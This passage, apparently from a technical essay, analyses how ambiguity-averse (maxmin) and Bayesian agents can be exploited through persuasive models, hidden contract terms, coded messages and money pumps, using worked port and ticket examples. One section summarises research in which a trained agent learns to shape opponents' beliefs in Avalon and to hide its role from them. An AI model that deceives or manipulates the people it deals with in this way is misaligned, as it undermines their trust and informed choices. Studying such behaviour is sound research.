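After two years, the odds in favour of 0.35 are typically about 130 to 1. The agent is then almost certain of a wrong rate and keeps paying nearly 35 dollars for tickets worth 20. Conditioning on evidence only compares the models the agent already has, so more data strengthens its belief in the least inaccurate one. A maxmin agent whose set of priors contains only those two rates has a worst case of 0.35, so it also pays up to 35 dollars.

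A counterparty can also supply the agent with a wrong model. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), the persuader cannot change the data but proposes a way to interpret it. The receiver adopts the proposal if it makes the known data at least as probable as the receiver's default model does. Schwartzstein and Sunderam contrast this with Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who controls the information while the judge's way of interpreting it stays fixed.

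In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially thinks that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that the rate never changes. This default model, which is true in the example, gives the next startup a 57 per cent chance of success. The persuader says that the entrepreneur has changed since the early failures, so only the last three startups count. That raises the forecast to 80 per cent. The probability of the whole record is

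constant rate: ∫ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7 per cent

changed rate: ∫ (1 − θ)² dθ · ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/12, or 8.3 per cent

The false model fits five times better, so the investor adopts it.

The persuader cannot make the investor believe just anything. In another of their examples, a broker wants Pat to buy a fund with high past returns. Pat thinks that 20 per cent of funds are good, and that high returns occur in 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones. His default model therefore gives high returns a probability of 35 per cent and makes this fund 43 per cent likely to be good. He will buy at 50 per cent. If the broker claimed that only good funds ever have high returns, the returns would have had a probability of only 20 per cent, and Pat would reject the story as a worse fit than his own. The broker's model must give high returns a probability of at least 35 per cent, so the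 most that Pat can come to believe is

0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 57 per cent

This is still enough to make him buy. The better the default model explains the data, the less room the persuader has.

More data doesn't necessarily protect the receiver. A longer record gives the persuader more dates at which to claim that things changed, and if outcomes are very random, the true model gives any particular record a low probability. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that, for this reason, even receivers who have heard the true model can be badly misled, though a large amount of data with only one possible interpretation does limit the persuader. Competing persuaders don't reliably lead the receiver to the truth either, because each proposes a model that fits the past too well, and the receiver then learns little from the data.

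Unlike the judge with a correct prior, this receiver can end up worse off on average than with no persuasion. The persuader needs to know the receiver's prior, its default model and which other models it would consider. Receivers differ in these respects, so a private message to each works better than a common one. Aina's *Tailored Stories* shows that the persuader can supply one or several interpretations in advance, without knowing what the receiver will observe.

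Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver is not fully Bayesian, because it cannot think of models itself, has no prior over them, and ignores both the persuader's motives and the fact that the persuader chose the story after seeing the data. A fully Bayesian investor would have decided beforehand how likely a change was. If the investor gave "no change" a probability of 0.9 and divided the other 0.1 equally among the four points at which the rate could have changed, the forecast after the same five startups would be 61 per cent, only 4 points above the default. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results are qualitatively similar when receivers are more skeptical of biased persuaders or average over models, but in this case averaging removes most of the effect.

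A maxmin investor that simply adds every proposed model to its set isn't swayed by the optimistic story, because its worst case is still 57 per cent. But a rival who wants the deal could say that each startup's success rate is drawn afresh, so the past is uninformative. This model fits the record better than the default does, giving it a probability of 1/32, or 3.1 per cent, and it lowers the investor's worst case to 50 per cent. If the investor needs at least 55 per cent, it withdraws and the rival gets the deal.

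### Training an agent to shape beliefs

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) trains an agent to influence what others believe in games such as Avalon, in which some players secretly work for the other side. Observers use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about a player's role each time that player acts. The agent estimates these beliefs, predicts how its next few actions will change them, and learns to choose actions that lead to beliefs under which it earns more reward. Although it gets no reward for deception itself, it can learn to hide its role from opponents and reveal it to allies.

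Sane and colleagues report that their agent outperformed both PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and an earlier method that explicitly rewards an agent for misleading observers. The gains were largest in games that mix cooperation and conflict. The agent has to know how observers interpret each action, and it has to estimate what they can see. Errors in these estimates carry into later steps when it plans further ahead.

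How much a player can change a Bayesian observer's beliefs depends on whether the observer understands how that player behaves. Suppose one player in three is a spy, and the observer thinks that loyal players support 80 per cent of proposals and spies 40 per cent. One vote in favour lowers the observer's estimate that a player is a spy from 1/3 to 1/5, and three in a row lower it to 1/17. A spy can therefore reduce suspicion by voting in favour every time. If the observer knew that spies vote just as loyal players do, its estimate would stay at 1/3.

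Sane and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the shaping agent affects a Bayesian opponent's behaviour only through the opponent's belief about the shaper's role. The shaper therefore needs to track a few probabilities instead of the opponent's entire strategy. In a long repeated game, however, exploiting a learner can require knowing how it responds to past payoffs. If the opponent kept a set of priors, the shaper would have to track a range of beliefs for each role. A shaper that knew the set and the maxmin rule could still predict the opponent's choices.

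## How a counterparty uses deliberately unclear terms against a maxmin agent

A counterparty that knows an agent keeps a set of priors can enlarge that set by leaving its own terms unclear. Building contracts demand "superior materials", and universities promote people for "research productivity and excellence", without saying exactly what counts. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) accept that some vagueness is unavoidable, but study designers who use it on purpose to get more out of an ambiguity-averse agent. In *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms*, Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2012) suspect that sellers keep auction reserve prices secret for the same reason.

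The buyer's wide range of probabilities limited how much the seller could gain from side bets on a market index. When terms are unclear, their designer decides what the agent is unsure about, and the same caution can work in the designer's favour.

### A job with hidden pay

A shipper hires the agent to find out which of the port's two terminals, north or south, has the shorter queue. Each terminal is equally likely to have it. Checking costs the agent 1 dollar, and guessing is free. The shipper never learns whether the answer was right, so the payment can depend only on the answer itself. A contract (a, b) pays a dollars for "north" and b dollars for "south".

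An ordinary contract, which announces payments of a for answering "north" and b for answering "south", never makes checking the agent's best choice. An agent that checks will answer "north" half the time and pays a dollar to check, so it expects (a + b)/2 − 1. Always giving the answer with the larger payment earns at least (a + b)/2, which is at least a dollar more.

Now suppose the shipper announces that either (2, 0) or (0, 2) applies. It has sealed its choice in an envelope, which it will open after the agent answers.

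| What the agent does | Worth under (2, 0) | Worth under (0, 2) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the queues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "north" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "south" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The maxmin agent is now willing to check, for an average payment that exactly covers the cost of checking. If the shipper raises the payment of 2 to 2.20, checking is worth 10 cents under both contracts and the agent strictly prefers it. Checking earns the same on average under either contract, while the payoff from each shortcut depends on which contract is in the envelope, and the agent values each shortcut as if the envelope held the worse contract for it.

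Dütting and colleagues state that an ordinary contract can get an agent to take an action unless some mixture of its other actions leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, at a lower average cost, while a hidden contract fails only if a single other action does this. Here, mixing the two shortcuts equally gives the same answers as checking and costs nothing, but neither shortcut does so alone.

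The envelope matters because the shipper must commit to a contract before it hears the answer. If it could choose afterwards, it would pay nothing for either answer. An agent that foresaw this would value checking at −1 dollar and refuse the job. The agent must also believe that the envelope could hold either contract. Suppose the two contracts were (2, 0) and (0, 4). If the agent checks, the first costs the shipper 1 dollar on average and the second costs 2, so the agent could guess that the envelope holds the first and answer "north" without checking. Dütting and colleagues therefore require every contract on the list to cost the designer the same when the agent does what the designer wants. They prove that this rule never hurts the designer, because it can scale down the more expensive contract, here from (0, 4) to (0, 2).

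### Why hidden terms gain nothing against a Bayesian agent

Let q be the probability that a Bayesian agent assigns to (2, 0). Always saying "north" is worth 2q dollars to it, and always saying "south" is worth 2(1 − q). These add up to 2, so one of them is worth at least 1 dollar, while checking is worth 0. The agent therefore takes a shortcut whatever it believes about the envelope.

This does not depend on the numbers. Let qₖ be the agent's probability that contract k applies, tⱼᵏ what that contract pays for outcome j, pᵢⱼ the probability of outcome j under action i, and cᵢ the cost of the action. Then

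Σₖ qₖ · (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ tⱼᵏ − cᵢ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · (Σₖ qₖ tⱼᵏ) − cᵢ

The right side is the value of action i under one ordinary contract, which pays the average amount Σₖ qₖ tⱼᵏ for outcome j. For an agent with a single belief, the hidden rules are equivalent to this contract, which the designer could have announced openly. If the agent is risk-averse, the equivalent ordinary contract pays with lottery tickets instead of averages. Di Tillio and colleagues likewise point out that a seller gains nothing by concealing its rules from an expected-utility buyer.

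The exception is an agent whose belief about the hidden contract is wrong. The equation describes what the agent chooses, but the designer pays according to the contract that actually applies. Suppose a delivery costs the agent 10 dollars, and the shipper promises 30 dollars if it is "prompt" but doesn't define the word. A Bayesian agent that gives itself an even chance of qualifying accepts and expects to gain 5 dollars. If nobody can meet the shipper's private definition, the agent loses 10 dollars. A maxmin agent that considers such a definition possible turns the job down. So would a Bayesian agent that treated the vague wording as evidence about the shipper and put its chance of qualifying below a third.

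An ambiguity-averse agent need not consider every probability possible. Suppose it puts the probability of the first contract between 0.5 − m and 0.5 + m, and the shipper offers (w, 0) or (0, w). Checking is worth w/2 − 1, and each shortcut is worth (0.5 − m) · w in the worst case. The agent checks only if w is at least 1/m, so the shipper must pay 1/(2m) on average to get it to check.

| Agent's range for the first contract | Average payment needed | Agent keeps |
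|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.50 only (Bayesian) | No payment is enough | – |

If the shipper values a reliable answer at 5 dollars, it will not hire an agent whose range is narrower than 0.40 to 0.60. In this job, a mildly ambiguity-averse agent therefore does better than a Bayesian agent, which the shipper can't trust to check, and better than an agent that fears every possibility. Di Tillio and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs cover every rule on the list. They show by example that hidden rules can still be profitable when the agent follows the smooth-ambiguity rule instead of maxmin.

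### When hidden terms take the agent's money

In the queue-checking job, the maxmin agent neither gained nor lost from the hidden contract. A shipper that could use only ordinary contracts would have no reason to pay the agent.

Dütting and colleagues give another example in which money does change hands, and we can move it to the port. There is one free berth, equally likely to be in the north or the south terminal, and it is worth 200 dollars to the shipper. Searching one terminal costs the agent 25 dollars and succeeds half the time. Searching both costs 75, because of the journey between them, and always succeeds. If the shipper pays a for a northern berth and b for a southern one, searching both terminals is better than searching only the north when

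(a + b)/2 − 75 ≥ a/2 − 25, which means b ≥ 100

The same comparison with the south gives a ≥ 100. The best ordinary contract therefore pays 100 dollars for a berth in either terminal, leaving the agent 25 dollars and the shipper 100.

Suppose that instead the shipper pays 150 dollars for a berth in one terminal and nothing for one in the other, without saying which. Searching both brings in 75 dollars on average and costs 75, so it is worth 0. Searching only one terminal loses 25 dollars if it is the wrong one. The maxmin agent searches both and keeps nothing, while the shipper keeps 125 dollars. A Bayesian agent expects at most 75 dollars for a berth in the terminal it thinks less likely to pay. This is below the 100 needed for it to search both, so the shipper has to offer it the ordinary contract. The maxmin agent earns 25 dollars less than it would by behaving as a Bayesian agent (its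 shortfall T), and the shipper earns 25 dollars more.

The designer's gain can be much larger. If some outcomes are harmful to the designer, Dütting and colleagues show that hidden terms can make a job profitable when no ordinary contract could. If every outcome is worth at least zero to the designer, hidden terms can earn it up to n − 1 times as much as the best ordinary contract, where n is the number of actions open to the agent, including doing nothing. The designer therefore gains nothing from hidden terms when the agent has only two actions. The agent can also gain. In one of their examples, the hidden contract makes more demanding work possible, which raises the designer's payoff from 3 to 4 and the agent's from 0 to 0.2.

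Sellers can use the same method. Di Tillio and colleagues study a seller with one item and a maxmin buyer who privately knows its value to them. The seller announces a set of pricing rules and commits to one without revealing which. For the buyer to fear every rule, all of them must bring in the same expected revenue. If the buyer can have N possible values, the seller needs at most N − 1 rules. As the number of values grows and each becomes less likely, the seller's share of the surplus rises, and with a continuous range of values the seller takes all of it.

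In the daily sale, the item is worth either 100 or 60 dollars to the buyer. With two values, only one rule is possible, so hiding the price alone gains the seller nothing. But Di Tillio and colleagues note that a seller can create more buyer types by asking for private information that has nothing to do with the item's value. For example, the seller could charge 99 dollars, or 60 to a buyer who applies for a discount and gives the last digit of its account number. The seller picks one digit in advance and keeps it secret, and a buyer who applies with that digit gets nothing that day.

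On a 100-dollar day, the maxmin buyer fears that any digit it gives is the void one, so it values the application at 0 and pays 99 dollars for a certain gain of 1. On a 60-dollar day it has nothing to lose by applying, and we assume that it does. If the digits are equally common, the seller earns

0.5 · 99 + 0.5 · 0.9 · 60 = 76.50 dollars a day

whichever digit is void, so the threat is credible. With an ordinary price it earned 60, and the whole surplus is 80. The buyer, who used to keep 20 dollars a day on average, keeps 50 cents. A Bayesian buyer on a 100-dollar day would apply with the digit it thought least likely to be void. That digit has at most a 10 per cent chance of being void, so the buyer would expect to gain at least 36 dollars.

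### Tossing a coin

A maxmin agent can protect itself in the envelope example by choosing between the shortcuts at random. If it tosses a fair coin and says "north" on heads and "south" on tails, it receives 2 dollars half the time under either contract, for an average of 1 dollar, while checking is worth 0. In the berth example, an agent that tosses a coin to decide which terminal to search expects 150/4 − 25 = 12.50 dollars under both hidden contracts. To make the agent search both terminals, the shipper would have to raise the hidden payment from 150 to 200, which would cost the shipper 100 on average, the same as the ordinary contract. In the daily sale, a buyer who picked a digit at random would get the discount nine times out of ten, whichever digit was void.

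Dütting and colleagues prove that hidden contracts gain the designer nothing if the agent can randomise over its actions. They use a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a mixture of actions and an opponent picks a payment schedule from all those that cost the designer the same when the agent does what the designer wants. By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a schedule against which no mixture gives the agent more than the hidden contract did. The designer can announce that schedule instead.

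The escape works only if the agent counts its own randomisation as a hedge. It has two ways of valuing the coin toss:

worst case of the average: min over contracts t of [½ · U(north, t) + ½ · U(south, t)] = 1

average of the worst cases: ½ · minₜ U(north, t) + ½ · minₜ U(south, t) = 0

Here U(north, t) is what the agent gets from saying "north" under contract t. The first calculation suits an agent that thinks the envelope's contents are fixed and independent of its coin. The second suits an agent that evaluates its position after the toss. If the coin came up heads, it has to say "north", which again has a worst case of 0.

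Howard Raiffa proposed the coin toss in 1961 as a reply to Ellsberg, and economists still disagree about whether tossing a coin in one's head removes ambiguity. Economists who study selling to maxmin buyers often assume that it does not. In *Auction design with ambiguity*, for instance, Baik and Hwang (2021) need to assume that bidders cannot hedge by randomising to justify the standard step of considering only simple auctions.

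*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) lists reasons why an ambiguity-averse person might not use the coin. The idea may not occur to them, or they may not follow the argument. They may have no fair coin, or may be unable to commit to its result and want to toss again each time it lands. The builder of an artificial agent can remove most of these obstacles by giving it a source of random numbers and making it act on the result. The agent must also keep the result from the shipper until the envelope is sealed, because a shipper who knew the coin had come up heads would put in (0, 2).

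Kuzmics and colleagues tested the hedging argument on 364 students, each of whom made one bet for 10 dollars. One box held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. The students could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also choose a coin bet, in which another participant tossed a coin after the draw to decide whether the bet was on green or yellow. White wins 49 per cent of the time and the coin bet 50 per cent, whatever the second box contains. Some students first watched two short videos, one explaining the hedging argument and the other pointing out that the chance of winning is still unknown once the coin has landed. For students without the coin bet, the videos suggested tossing an imaginary coin.

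| Coin bet offered | Videos | Bet on white | Took the coin bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 45 per cent | – |
| No | Both | 58 per cent | – |
| Yes | None | 37 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Yes | Both | 23 per cent | 55 per cent |

After both videos, far more students bet on white when they had to imagine the coin than when somebody else would toss it (p < 0.001). Kuzmics and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data. The rise from 45 to 58 per cent may be due to chance, since the videos had no significant effect on choices when there was no coin bet (p = 0.142). Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that many people would like to randomise but cannot commit to doing so on their own. Still, 23 per cent bet on white even when they could have had the ready-made coin bet, and an agent that follows the maxmin rule would never do that. The students also had little reason to think hard,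 because the extra percentage point was worth only 10 cents, whereas the coin in the berth example is worth 12.50 dollars to the agent.

*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports an earlier, smaller experiment by the same researchers with the same two boxes, in which the draws themselves could replace a coin toss. The 27 students planned a bet for each possible result of two preliminary draws from the unknown box. Green then yellow is exactly as likely as yellow then green, whatever the box contains, so a student who bets on green after the first sequence and on yellow after the second wins half the time when the draws differ. Yet 17 of the 27 planned to bet on white in both cases. The sample is too small to estimate the true share precisely, but most of these students missed the hedge even though they didn't need to toss or imagine a coin.

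### Messages in an unknown code

A designer can also hide the meaning of a message, and the coin toss doesn't protect the agent against this. *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011) gives an example with an urn, which we can again restate using the port. The agent knows that the port will stay open with probability 2/3 and can choose between two bets.

| Bet | Port stays open | Port closes | Average |
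|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Before receiving any message, a maxmin agent faces no ambiguity and would choose A. The designer, who knows what will happen and wants the agent to choose B, sends the word "red" or "green" before the agent chooses. Either "red" means the port will stay open and "green" means it will close, or the other way round. The agent does not know which code the designer is using.

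Suppose the agent hears "red" and updates separately under each possible code. Under one code the port is certain to stay open, and under the other it is certain to close, so the agent's probability has spread from 2/3 to both 0 and 1. The same happens if it hears "green". Theorists call this dilation. A's worst case is now 0 and B's is 1, so the agent chooses B whichever word it hears and gives up a third of a dollar on average. Tossing a coin between the bets doesn't help, because any chance of getting A lowers the worst case.

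A Bayesian agent cannot choose B in response to both words. It prefers A whenever it thinks the port is more likely than not to stay open, and its probabilities of that after the two words must average to 2/3, so it still chooses A after at least one of them. If it thinks the two codes are equally likely, it learns nothing from either word.

Bose and Renou use such messages to make people report private information truthfully when they would otherwise lie. Their published paper (2014) characterises every outcome a designer can achieve with ambiguous messages. The result is for partial implementation, meaning that the outcome is one equilibrium of the designer's rules, though there may be others. The designer commits to the code and to the rule that turns reports into outcomes, and only the code is secret. Bose and Renou's 2011 version allows people to randomise, whereas Di Tillio and colleagues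 consider only buyers who do not. They also state there that the method can achieve more than unambiguous rules only if people are dynamically inconsistent in some form. An agent that decided in advance to choose A whatever it heard, and kept to that plan, would be safe.

The same condition limits what the prosecutor can gain from an ambiguous investigation, the method that Beauchêne, Li and Li studied in 2019. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) shows that a sender with no aversion to ambiguity can get as close as it likes to the best result that leaves a maxmin receiver no worse off than with no information. For the prosecutor, this limit is convicting 60 per cent of defendants, since any more convictions would make the judge right less than 70 per cent of the time. He can already reach it with an ordinary investigation, and ambiguity can help a sender only when an ordinary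 investigation falls short of the limit. Ambiguity also gains the sender nothing if the receiver is ambiguity-neutral, or if the sender follows the maxmin rule. In *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Cheng, 2020), the sender gains nothing from it when both sides follow the maxmin rule and the receiver keeps to its plan.

### Contracts with nothing to hide

An agent that can neither randomise nor keep to a plan could still refuse certain kinds of terms. Dütting and colleagues call a class of contracts ambiguity-proof if the designer can never save money by hiding which contract in the class applies. They prove that a class is ambiguity-proof exactly when, for any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome.

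Pure commissions pass the test. Suppose the shipper pays either 10 or 20 per cent of what the agent brings in, and won't say which. The 10 per cent contract is worse for the agent whatever action it takes, so a maxmin agent behaves as if 10 per cent were certain, and the shipper could get the same result by offering 10 per cent openly. Contracts that combine a fixed fee with a commission can fail. A fee of 30 dollars with no commission pays more than a 20 per cent commission on small jobs and less on large ones, so a designer that hides which of the two applies can deter some shortcuts with the fee and others with the commission. The berth contracts also fail, because each pays more than the other in one of the terminals.

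To do this, a designer needs at most one contract per possible outcome or one fewer than the number of actions, whichever is smaller, and each can pay for a single outcome. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) studies designers who may use only a fixed number of contracts. Dütting and colleagues show that two contracts are enough if costlier actions always make better outcomes relatively more likely.

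## Money pumps and trades offered one at a time

Even when nobody hides any terms, a maxmin agent can lose money to a counterparty that knows nothing about the port but controls the order in which offers and news arrive.

### Two sales judged separately

Suppose the agent whose range for the strike is 0.3 to 0.6 owns one ticket on the strike and one against it, so it will collect 100 dollars whatever happens. The stranger offers 31 dollars for the ticket on the strike. Taken alone, that ticket is worth 30 dollars in the worst case, so the agent sells it. The stranger then offers 41 dollars for the other ticket, which taken alone is worth 40 dollars in the worst case, and the agent sells that too. It now has 72 dollars instead of a guaranteed 100.

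The agent used a probability of 0.3 to value one ticket and 0.6 to value the other, and both cannot be right. For any two holdings X and Y, with each minimum taken over the agent's set of priors,

min E[X + Y] ≥ min E[X] + min E[Y]

An ambiguity-averse agent that values two holdings together uses a single worst-case prior for both, but if it values them separately, it uses the worst prior for each. For a Bayesian agent whose utility is proportional to money, the value of the two holdings together equals the sum of their separate values, so it can safely judge each trade separately.

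A maxmin agent that considers everything it owns refuses the first offer. Selling the first ticket for 31 dollars would leave it with the cash and a ticket against the strike, together worth 71 dollars in the worst case, while keeping both tickets guarantees 100. It asks at least 60 for the first ticket and then at least 40 for the second. As long as its set of priors stays the same, no series of trades can leave it worse off in every state, because it never accepts a trade that lowers the worst-case value of everything it holds.

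The agent can also safely judge each trade by the change it makes. Selling the strike ticket at 31 changes the expected value of the agent's position by 31 − 100p, which is −29 at worst, so the agent refuses. Every trade the agent accepts this way has a non-negative expected value under every prior, so the trades together do too, and they cannot add up to a certain loss.

Risk aversion can cause the same mistake. Suppose a Bayesian agent's utility is the square root of its money, and it values each ticket as if it owned nothing else. It would sell the two tickets for just over 20.25 and 30.25 dollars and lose nearly 50 dollars. If it counted 10,000 dollars of other wealth, it would value each ticket only about 6 cents below its expected value. Riskless wealth does not help the maxmin agent, which has to consider the other ticket to avoid the loss. A software agent cannot do that if it handles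 each offer in a separate session with no record of the others.

Even if the ambiguity-averse agent considers all its holdings, it doesn't know what the next offer will be. If the stranger offers a ticket on the strike for 40 dollars and a ticket against it for 50 at the same time, the agent buys both. If the offers arrive one after the other without warning, it refuses each because the worst-case loss is 10 dollars. The Bayesian agent buys both tickets either way, since it values them at 45 and 55 dollars.

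### News that widens the range

A maxmin agent that keeps track of all its holdings can still get into trouble if it learns something between trades. Suppose it owns a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a fair coin landed heads (event H). The coin has already been tossed, but the agent hasn't seen the result. The agent also knows little about whether a foreign port will close (event U), so its probabilities for U range from 0.2 to 0.8. The coin and the port are independent. A messenger who knows both outcomes will soon announce "match" if the coin landed heads and the port closed, or if the coin landed tails and the port stayed open. Otherwise, the messenger will announce "no match". The stranger, who knows neither outcome, will then offer 40 dollars for the ticket.

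Before the announcement, the ticket is worth 50. If u is the probability that the port closes, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | match) = 0.5u / (0.5u + 0.5(1 − u)) = u

P(H | no match) = 0.5(1 − u) / (0.5(1 − u) + 0.5u) = 1 − u

If the messenger says "match", the coin landed heads only if the port closed, and the agent knows very little about the port. Its range of probabilities for heads therefore widens from exactly 0.5 to 0.2 through 0.8. The same happens if the messenger says "no match". Either way, the ticket's worst-case value falls to 20 dollars, so the agent accepts the 40 dollars.

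If the agent foresees this, it knows it will end up with 40 dollars if it waits for the news. So when the stranger offers to cancel the messenger for 5 dollars, the agent pays, because the ticket less 5 dollars is worth 45 to it. It could have kept both the ticket and the 5 dollars by declining every offer. If the stranger planned to offer only 21 dollars for the ticket, the agent would pay up to 29 to avoid the news.

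An agent that doesn't look ahead can lose more. Suppose it spends 49 dollars on the coin ticket, which it values at 50. After the announcement, it sells the ticket for 21. It has lost 28 dollars whichever way the coin landed, and the stranger can repeat this with another coin.

Nobody can do this to an agent that has a single prior and updates by conditioning. Like the judge's probabilities, its probabilities after the news must average out to its probability before, so if the ticket would be worth less than 40 dollars to it after either announcement, the ticket is worth less than 40 now. A Bayesian agent that thinks the port is 70 per cent likely to close would even pay up to 5 dollars to hear the news. It would keep the ticket after "match", when the ticket is worth 70 dollars, and sell it for 40 after "no match", when it is worth 30. That averages 55 dollars, compared with 50 without the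 news.

The maxmin agent's maximum loss grows with the width of its range. If the range for U runs from 0.5 − m to 0.5 + m, the ticket is worth 50 − 100m dollars to the agent after either announcement, so the agent gives up at most 100m dollars per ticket. For a range of 0.45 to 0.55, the maximum is 5 dollars.

This is dilation, which the designer's coded messages also caused in the previous section. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, cite an example by the statistician Peter Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The probability that the second toss lands heads is 1/2 before we see the first, but could be anything from 0 to 1 afterwards. Grünwald and Halpern think this wider range can be quite reasonable, but that it works poorly with the worst-case rule.

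### The general argument

The messenger example assumes that the agent follows the maxmin rule and updates by conditioning every prior in its set on the news. Elga and Gustafsson derive a money pump from much weaker assumptions, so their result also covers theories of ambiguity aversion that nobody has proposed yet. They first prove that an ambiguity-averse agent must expect to reverse one of its preferences. They then prove that an agent with this expectation will pay to prevent the reversal.

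For the reversal, they start with an agent that meets their definition of ambiguity aversion, with H as the unambiguous event and U as the ambiguous one. They assume that the agent can rank all bets consistently, both before and after any news, that its tastes for outcomes stay the same, and that it knows all this about itself. Their last assumption, Learning Elimination, is that once the agent has learned something, only the possibilities it hasn't ruled out affect how it compares two bets. If we know that a lottery drew either 5 or 18, it no longer matters what a ticket would have paid on 7. Many theories of ambiguity aversion are compatible with this assumption.

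Now the agent learns whether H and U match. Every bet on or against U then pays the same as some bet on or against H.

| News | A bet on U now pays like | A bet against U now pays like |
|---|---|---|
| Match | A bet on H | A bet against H |
| No match | A bet against H | A bet on H |

Suppose that after hearing "no match", the agent would prefer a bet against H to a bet on H. A bet on U would then pay the same as a bet against H, so the agent would also prefer a bet on U to a bet on H. After "match", bets on U and on H pay the same, so it would be indifferent between them. It therefore knows that, whatever it hears, it will consider a bet on U at least as good as a bet on H, even though it now prefers the bet on H.

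Suppose instead that after "no match" the agent would find a bet on H at least as good as a bet against H. A bet against U then pays the same as a bet on H, so the agent would also find the bet against U at least as good as the bet against H. After "match", the bets against U and against H pay the same. The agent again expects a reversal, this time between the bets against H and against U. Our maxmin agent is in this position, because it now values a bet against heads at 50 and a bet against the closure at 20, but will value both at 20 after either announcement.

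Call the bet that the agent prefers now X and the other one Y. To get from the reversal to a pump, Elga and Gustafsson assume that attaching a penalty to a bet always makes it worse. They also assume that when the agent prefers X to Y, some penalty is small enough for it to still prefer the penalised X to Y. Let X⁻ be X with a small penalty and X⁻⁻ be X with a slightly larger one. The agent's present ranking is

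X ≻ X⁻ ≻ X⁻⁻ ≻ Y

The agent starts with X⁻ and can either switch to X⁻⁻ immediately or wait for the news and then choose between X⁻ and Y. After either announcement, it will find Y at least as good as X, and therefore strictly better than X⁻, because the small penalty breaks any tie. So if it waits, it will end up with Y, which it currently ranks below X⁻⁻. It therefore switches to X⁻⁻ now, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept X⁻.

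This step requires the agent to choose rationally at every point it can reach without first choosing irrationally, and to foresee that it will do so. Ken Binmore objected to stronger versions of this reasoning, in which the agent must expect to choose rationally even after making a mistake. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 argument against ambiguity aversion used a stronger version and also needed lotteries with known odds. Elga and Gustafsson give a variant for agents that do not look ahead. The agent that buys the coin ticket for 49 dollars and sells it for 21 follows the same pattern.

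Their proof leaves out agents that use ambiguity only to break exact ties, because even the smallest penalty would change such an agent's choice. It also does not establish the size of the penalty, which might be a few cents for an agent with a narrow range.

### Which assumption to reject

A defender of ambiguity aversion can reject one of these assumptions, or accept that the agent pays but deny that paying is a mistake. The table shows what each kind of agent does with the coin ticket when the stranger will buy it for 40 dollars at any time.

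| Agent | Assumption it rejects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks to its original plan | It chooses by its current preferences at each step | Hears the news and keeps the ticket |
| Updates so as to fit its plan | Learning Elimination | Hears the news and keeps the ticket |
| Has a rectangular set of priors | It prefers the clear bets to the murky ones | Sells the ticket before the news |
| Trades only if every prior agrees | It can rank all bets | Hears the news and keeps the ticket |
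| Looks ahead and expects to give in | None | Pays 5 dollars to avoid the news |

Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Lara Buchak have defended resolute agents, which stick to their plans. In the worst case, keeping the coin ticket whatever the messenger says is worth 50 dollars, compared with 40 for always selling it and 30 for selling it after only one of the announcements. The resolute agent therefore plans to keep the ticket and does so, although selling will look better to it once it has heard the news. Designers could perhaps build this kind of resolve into an artificial agent.

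Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such an agent would let money it has already spent affect its choices. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent will learn whether the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red and wins 10 dollars if it is right. It can pay 3 dollars in advance to also win 10 dollars if the ball is yellow. If it pays, its best plan is to bet on red, because the red and yellow balls always total 80. That plan is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 dollars. Without paying, its best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 3.33 dollars, so it pays. At a price of 4 dollars, it would not pay. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets on red if it has paid and on black if it hasn't, although the rest of the game is the same in both cases.

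When a resolute agent gets an offer it never expected, it also has to work out what it would have decided before the news if it had known about the offer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a Bayesian agent only has to work out what to do in the situation it faces, which can be far simpler.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff change how the agent updates so that it keeps to its plan. When news arrives, the agent discards whichever priors would lead it to abandon the plan. After "match", the coin ticket is worth 100u, so the agent has to discard every value of u below 0.4 to prefer the ticket to 40 dollars. After "no match", it has to discard every value above 0.6. If the stranger offered 30 dollars instead of 40, the agent would discard only values below 0.3 after "match" and above 0.7 after "no match". Its beliefs about the foreign port therefore depend on the price offered for the ticket.

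Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent is fitting its beliefs to its payoffs. In their urn example, an agent that has paid the 3 dollars must put the chance of red between 1/3 and 2/3 after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, while one that hasn't paid can allow anything from 0 to 2/3. The stranger could exploit the agent if it also used the trimmed range for other decisions. If the stranger offered 49 dollars for the coin ticket after "match", the agent would discard every value of u below 0.49. The stranger could then sell it a ticket on the foreign port for 48 dollars, though it would have paid at most 20 before.

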